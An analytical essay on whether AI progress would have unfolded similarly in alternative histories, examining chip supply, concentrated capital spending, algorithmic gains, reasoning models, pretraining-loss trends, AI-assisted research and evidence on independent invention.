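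Over short periods, the growth comes in steps. The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Each of those doublings depended on a few specific products.

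A single product can dominate a quarter's growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. By comparison, growth of 2.5× a year is equivalent to 26% a quarter.

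Suppose a design flaw had delayed Blackwell by nine months. If Nvidia develops its next generation in parallel and releases it on the original schedule, the gap closes. If each generation has to wait for the previous one, every later product is also nine months late. We can't determine which of these is true from the average of 49%.

It is hard to tell whether the trend has already changed. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new computing power has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its Rubin chips, and its July results included no sales of them.

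Some of the smoothness also comes from how researchers assemble the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, and most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two. When a company's figures cover a different quarter, a half-year or a whole year, Epoch assumes a constant rate of sales within that period. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it removes from the data the short disruptions that a test for damping would need.

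The largest machines have grown at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by 1.6× a year, while hardware costs rose by 1.9× a year. Owners choose how many chips to buy, so a change in their spending could alter roughly half of this performance trend (in logarithmic terms).

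### Two warnings about extrapolation

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing 11.5× a year. Extrapolating that trend would have greatly overestimated later growth. The 10,000-fold increase since 2020 corresponds to 5.7 years of growth at 5× a year. Doubling every 3.4 months for the same 5.7 years would have produced a roughly 1.2-million-fold increase.

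In 2022 CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, argued that the growth of computing power could not continue for long and might already be slowing. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion among the many processors that had to work together. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not manage all of these problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's rate of growth.

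CSET was right that growth of 11.5× a year would not last, but a rough comparison suggests that the expected slowdown mostly did not happen. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that popularized deep learning in 2012. That is an average of 5.3× a year over eight years, almost the same as the 5× a year that Epoch AI reports since 2020. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from only two models, while the second is a later trend.

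The obstacles were real, and chips are still scarce, but CSET seems to have underestimated how much companies would spend. I expect spending to be the hardest part of the trend to forecast, because it depends on investors' beliefs about the future value of AI, which a product like ChatGPT can change very quickly.

Epoch AI (2026) describes a more optimistic study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, of whether growth in chips, power and data can continue until 2030. The study found that the likely bottlenecks could all be overcome.

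### When investment falls everywhere at once

Five companies account for a very large part of current spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists their expected capital spending for 2026, which goes to data centers, chips and other infrastructure. The squared shares add up to H, the measure of concentration from the previous section:

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 (up to) | Share | Share squared |
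| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 26.6% | 0.071 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $205 billion | 24.8% | 0.061 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 20.5% | 0.042 |
| Meta | $145 billion | 17.5% | 0.031 |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | $88 billion | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| Total | $828 billion | 100% | 0.216 |

An H of 0.216 is equivalent to 4.6 equal companies. If each company's spending varied independently by 20%, the total would vary by 9.3%. (The table leaves out smaller spenders and includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so H is only approximate.)

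It is doubtful that the companies' spending plans change independently. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) tracks the plans of the four largest spenders. Between January and July 2026, all four raised their plans, by roughly $80 billion in total. Between July and October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Amazon and Google changed nothing. The small changes after July offset each other, but the large increases before then did not. Nobody has measured the correlation between the five companies' spending, but if it were 0.5 for every pair, their total would vary by 15.6% instead of 9.3%, as if there were fewer than two independent spenders.

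So far the common shocks have mostly pushed spending up. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' 2026 spending at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Then, on October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worries about AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from Intel.

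A fall in share prices doesn't immediately reduce how many chips companies buy. The four companies still expected to spend more in 2027, and long-term contracts commit them to some of their plans. According to Fitzgerald, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital spending for the year. With such contracts in place, a panic that lasts a few weeks may end before it affects any orders.

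A longer panic would be more serious now than a few years ago, because the companies can no longer pay for everything out of their own profits. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They increasingly need to borrow, and lenders can all become nervous at the same time.

The Bank of England warned about the risks of AI financing in November 2026. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, more than double the previous amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total exposure, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, was just over $4 trillion. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex,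 circular and opaque" (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

A credit crisis would clearly change the aggregate trend, but whether it would make two histories diverge depends on its cause. If the companies have borrowed more than AI revenue can ever repay, a crisis may come in nearly every history, and only its date would differ. If lenders could either stay calm or panic, one bad earnings report might determine which they do. In either case, training compute could grow much more slowly. If spending stayed flat and other improvements continued at the same pace, it would double about every two years instead of every five months. Growth might be slower still, since under Wright's law chips get cheaper partly because people buy more of them.

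### A few buyers and even fewer suppliers

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the spending on them. Epoch AI estimates in its overview of AI chips that Nvidia's designs provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Nvidia therefore contributes at least 0.66², or about 0.44, to H, which is at least twice the figure for the five spenders. The market for chip designs is at least as concentrated as one split equally among 2.3 companies.

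Nvidia's rivals don't provide much independence either. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, but like Nvidia they rely on a single manufacturer, TSMC, whose most important factories are in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the tiny features of a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, but it supplied only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. In leading-edge manufacturing H is close to 1, so shocks to individual producers barely average out, and an earthquake in Taiwan could delay every major developer at once.

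Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that Chinese companies together held just over 5%. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025.

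However, a shortage of chips can also make small differences matter less. Most major AI companies want more chips than they can get. If one cancels an order, another will probably buy the chips, so the world's total computing power hardly changes. During a shortage, the total depends mainly on how much TSMC and the memory makers can produce. One bottleneck is packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors to memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

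The same mechanism might make up for the loss of a whole AI developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If one of the five had never existed, its competitors or a new company could have rented its share. The total would be about the same, but different people would control that share. The mechanism offsets only differences among buyers, and only while demand exceeds supply. A mistake at TSMC would still affect everyone, and a credit crisis could end the shortage.

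### How much would slower growth delay AI?

A one-time setback delays every later milestone by the same amount, but a lower growth rate delays each milestone by more than the one before. A thousand-fold increase in compute takes 4.3 years at 5× a year and 7.5 years at 2.5× a year. A million-fold increase takes 8.6 and 15.1 years.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in computing power could affect AI capabilities. They measured capabilities by *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially.

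In their model, a developer's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also require compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute, and λ/β is the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in experimental compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

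They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress toward it takes place during the slow period.

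The evidence for the formula is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as expected, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The formula also assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits experiments. It would fail if AI systems did so much of the research that progress accelerated without additional chips, and the delays could then be much shorter.

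In the model, if two histories have the same computing power but the second is missing an algorithmic idea, the second has easier discoveries left to make, so it closes half of the gap within months. If the second instead has half as much computing power and both grow at the same rate, it stays behind permanently in both computing power and algorithms. These results follow from the model's assumptions about how research works, which the comparison of Llama and Qwen models did not test.

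## Does algorithmic progress come from many small gains or a few large ones?

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if researchers miss an algorithmic idea, they soon make up part of the lost progress because easier discoveries are still available. This is plausible if the idea is one of hundreds, but much less so if it accounts for most of a decade's progress.

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing how much training compute different methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 100 units and a new one needs 25, the new one has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the overall rate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months. Amodei guessed a gain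 of 4× a year (a halving every 6 months), and *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study, estimated 3× a year (a halving every 7.5 months).

These estimates agree well, but the same average rate could come from very different discoveries. Suppose that discoveries arrive at random, that each one multiplies efficiency by the same factor, and that efficiency grows by 3× a year on average. After five years, the typical total is 3⁵, or 243×. The number of discoveries varies between reruns, with a variance equal to its mean, so the logarithm of the total has a standard deviation of

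√(ln 243 × ln g),

where g is the gain from one discovery. This gives:

| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries needed per year | Total after five years typically off by a factor of | Equivalent delay or lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 110 | 1.3 | 2.6 months |
| 10% | 11.5 | 2.1 | 8 months |
| 2× | 1.6 | 7 | 1.8 years |
| 10× | 0.5 | 35 | 3.2 years |

With tenfold discoveries, about 9% of reruns would go five years without any progress at all.

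The questionable assumption here is that ideas arrive at random times. If ten laboratories are all a few months away from the same idea, the date of its discovery hardly varies between possible histories, even if the idea gives a tenfold gain or more.

### What the gains consisted of

An analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older or simpler versions, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

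The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the improvements together achieved only 7.9×. This overlap supports the damping view, because missing one improvement would probably reduce the total by less than its separate gain suggests.

Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× at this small scale. So they checked whether some inventions become more valuable as compute increases. They trained a range of transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less. They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023:

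| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second change corrected researchers' 2020 advice that developers should spend most of their extra compute on larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

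The total in the table is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000×. Even if many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for more than 70% of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe the result as punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

One invention can still produce a smooth trend. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as developers use more compute, by about 63% a year in the extrapolation, without anybody inventing anything new. When the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same models have a constant 2× advantage, which comes from a technique called mixture of experts, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero. A steady rate is therefore poor evidence that many independent discoveries have averaged out, because it may reflect steady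 growth in compute.

These figures give an upper limit of sorts on the delay if Noam Shazeer hadn't overheard the transformer team. If the transformer had never appeared and nobody had found anything better than the LSTM, developers would have needed more than 352 times as much compute to match the models of 2023. With training compute growing by 5× a year, that is a delay of at least 3.6 years. But it's hard to believe that nobody would have found anything better.

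The extrapolation is also long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change the 352× figure considerably. Thousands of people have tuned transformers but few have tried to tune large LSTMs, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers mention a precedent, an older training method that seemed hopeless for transformers until somebody found the right settings.

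### Small gains between the large ones

Research on a fixed design looks different. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or less than 5% per record on average.

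Fairly easy ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, produced about a 21× improvement, while deeper ideas produced only about 1.5×. Most ideas also came from outside the contest. Techniques taken directly from papers and libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and inventions made during the contest gave 1.6×. If one contributor had not taken part, someone else could have drawn on the same papers.

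But the contest started with a transformer, so it missed the largest change, which was the transformer itself. It also used a small model, so it couldn't identify ideas that only help at large scale. The list of records also leaves out every idea that failed. At least one deep idea did matter elsewhere. Muon, an optimizer that originated in the speedrun, was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

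Other technologies mostly progress without large jumps. The research group AI Impacts searched history for events that put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and found ten robust cases. One was the first nuclear weapon, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The group looked for likely candidates, so we can't infer from its ten cases how often a typical technology jumps. The transformer falls far short of a century's progress. Its gain at 2017 compute levels was about 77×, or about four years of progress at 3× a year.

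### Did progress speed up?

The efficiency studies stop at 2023, and developers have since introduced *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

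Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had become faster. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% reliability;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves. Three were built from straight lines: a single line, a pair of lines fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest, and a line that could bend once, wherever the data suggested. The other five steepened over time, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

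A flexible curve can fit the past well and still be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, used it to predict later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months.

The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated cover mainly programming and mathematics, where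 a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

I find the acceleration convincing, but not the exact form of the break. The researchers didn't fit their eight curves to the later data, but they chose the curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived. Developers also began to use more computing power per answer at about the time those models arrived, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one idea.

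The measures themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the time horizons with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. METR's researchers also warn, in the title of their latest update, that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

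### One discovery or several?

Suppose reasoning models double the speed of progress and arrive a year later in one history than in another. During that year, the late history makes half as much progress as the early one. Once it has the models, it needs half a year to reach the point where the early history was when they arrived. The early history moves ahead at the same speed, so the late one stays half a year behind. If reasoning models triple the speed, it stays eight months behind. The gap keeps growing only if the late history never gets them. Damping therefore depends on whether other laboratories would have found the method, and how soon.

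In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this reading, two companies went through the same speed-up about a year apart, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

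If that is right, and if Anthropic would have done the same without OpenAI, then removing OpenAI from history would have delayed the break by about a year and left the frontier about half a year behind, which would be a mild form of contingency. However, Anthropic could see that OpenAI's approach worked, and knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to find. Anthropic's success therefore shows that the method didn't depend on one group of people, but not that Anthropic would have discovered it independently.

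The lag may also have been shorter than a year for the initial gains. Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, but the score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from 132.9 to 140.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a base model, one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, predicts unseen text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means that it is about 47%.

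On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress on prediction is key to understanding progress in general.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, and two straight lines that meet in February 2026 fit them well. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och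 kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Part of the bend could be an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The change in tokenization, at least, happened almost two years before the bend.

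The same bend doesn't appear in measures of what the finished models can do. 机器之心 gives the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that the mismatch also arises because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that progress on this can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly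 changes.

This is some of the better evidence for damping in AI. Pretraining, one of the two main routes to better models, produced very little at OpenAI for years, but the company's models kept improving because the other route, reasoning, worked. Capability scores alone would not have revealed the stall in pretraining. But a second route may not always be available. If reasoning models had come two years later, everyone would presumably have noticed the stall.

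### Recovery from a setback

One explanation for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss is that the company had been doing badly and then fixed the problem. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the ideas that had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for another large training run.

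In this case, the steep decline is evidence for damping. The ideas and chips remained available through the bad years, so progress after the setback was faster than normal. If OpenAI had solved the problem in 2024, its loss would have fallen earlier and more gradually, and might have reached much the same level by late 2026. The drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra equals 6.4 years of decline at the earlier rate, but that rate is a poor guide to normal progress if the company was in trouble for most of the period.

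Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to 机器之心, the company's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025 and 0.225 in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 a year in the second, which is only 1.7 times as fast. The last value is for an unreleased model, so the recent decline looks somewhat faster than it would with released models alone. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so their losses aren't comparable. But according to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference in shape to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's continued to fall.

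A recovery can't easily explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Larger training runs don't seem to be the main reason either. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and some used far fewer. Kaplan attributes the speedup to algorithmic progress, which he says has become the dominant source of improvement, although experiments still need enormous amounts of computing power. This suggests that the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found does not fully explain progress after 2023.

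### AI that speeds up AI research

The rival explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase.

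Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public data can certainly be interpreted in other ways. nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's acceleration as a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up from reasoning. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the data well with a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump *alone*, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration would imply much less help from AI than a doubling does.

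If AI is the cause, the acceleration could reinforce itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Such feedback works against damping. Suppose research doubles in speed once AI reaches a certain level of ability, and one history reaches that level six months after another. The later history still passes through the same stages six months behind. But once both have sped up, six months contain twice as much progress, so the gap in ability at any given date has doubled.

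This could matter more for competition between firms than for the dates when AI reaches given levels of ability. A six-month lead would put a company further ahead of its rivals in ability than it would have in 2024, unless those rivals could copy its methods or buy access to its models.

Higher benchmark scores also may not translate into faster research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

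### A company that reported no speed-up

If heavy use of AI assistance speeds up research, the speedup should appear at every leading developer. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported progress at a steady rate, without significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

This favors company-specific explanations: OpenAI repaired its pretraining, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, and Google DeepMind had neither kind of break. But each company chooses how to measure its own progress, and a gradual acceleration would be hard to see in a short record. Google DeepMind's position also seems less settled than the October report implied. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on November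 29.

The next few OpenAI models should make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If the company was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly, perhaps at about the average rate since GPT-4o, 0.057 a year. It would then go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 0.70 by late 2027. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it would be near 0.61 by then. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, but that fits either rate. The model would be about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the fast rate and six months ahead at the slower one, and companies often hold models that long before release.

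## Would other people have built much the same AI?

If Noam Shazeer hadn't overheard the transformer team, the delay to the transformer would have depended largely on whether anyone else was close to the same idea. The same is true of reasoning models and most of the other inventions behind modern AI.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, believe that somebody is nearly always close. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that whatever people choose now, they will invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" and by much the same route. They compare history to a stream that flows into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still ends up on the valley floor. (The essay closes with a job advertisement, so its authors gain if engineers believe that automation will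 come with or without them.)

Their argument about invention has three premises:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, which limits what people can build at any given time.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.

The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution. It also argues that bans on powerful technologies fail, but that claim is about competition and could be false even if the argument about invention is sound.

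### How strict is the order of inventions?

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before people knew how to grind lenses. But this dependence fixes the order only within a chain of inventions. Ten inventions in a single chain can appear in only one order, but if they form two separate chains of five, they can appear in 252 different orders.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize that the Cosmos Institute published, makes the same point about computer security. Both attack tools and defenses require computer networks, but nothing in the technology makes the attack tools come first. (Drago co-founded a rival sort of AI company, so neither side is disinterested.)

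Asterisk describes an attempt to chart the real technology tree, which so far has more than 1,550 technologies and about 1,700 links between them. Having only 1.1 links per technology would allow the technologies to be invented in an enormous number of different orders, but the chart is unfinished and many links are missing. Some of the links connect a technology to an earlier one that was helpful but not necessary. For example, Scotch tape, invented in 1930, led to the isolation of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, but somebody could presumably have isolated graphene without tape.

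### How often do two people have the same idea?

The evidence for rapid and repeated invention includes cases where two people invented nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876 with nearly identical designs for a telephone. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937.

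The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery, was the norm and that single discoveries were the exceptions that needed explaining. He collected 261 cases in 1961 and noted that scholars had themselves been independently identifying this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley draws much the same conclusion from surveys of hundreds of major technologies and adds that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

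However, anyone who looks for double discoveries will find some, and a list of them doesn't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. If people had made a million discoveries by 1961, and only one in a thousand had a second, independent discoverer, there would have been 1,000 double discoveries, almost four times as many as Merton found.

Measuring how often researchers independently make the same discovery requires a sample that wasn't selected for such coincidences. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

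Hill and Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so even teams beaten to publication leave a record. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

The rate for patents seems to be far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 decisions from these proceedings between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

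### What if the inventor had never existed?

Simultaneous discovery matters here mainly as evidence of how much later an idea would have been found if its first discoverer had dropped out. If there is a fixed probability p each year that somebody else finds the idea, the chance that it is still missing after t years is (1−p)^t.

| Chance of discovery per year | Still missing after 5 years | Still missing after 20 years | Median wait |
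| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | 1.9 years |

The 0.8% comes from patent applications that examiners rejected because an earlier patent already covered the invention. Clancy uses these rejections to estimate that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. The estimate could be too low, because many inventors search the records and give up before they apply, or too high, because some applicants had copied the earlier invention. The 2.5% is the rate for ordinary scientific papers. At either rate, most ideas would still be missing after twenty years, which is evidence against the damping view.

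But most papers and patents don't matter much, and important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore uses 10% as an illustrative figure for an important idea, and concludes that the central ideas in a body of knowledge are robust but the minor ones are not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

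In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter took about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia list of those made between 1800 and 1970 that had a profound effect on the world, and searched the history of each for other inventors. For 105 (55%), somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. These rates are much more informative than Merton's list because Potter's sample included inventions for their importance, not for how many inventors they had.

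Potter's figures could be too high or too low. It is often hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started work on vulcanized rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Some of the other inventors would have been poor substitutes. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. But rivals often stop when they hear that somebody has succeeded, so 38% may understate how many of these inventions would have arrived anyway.

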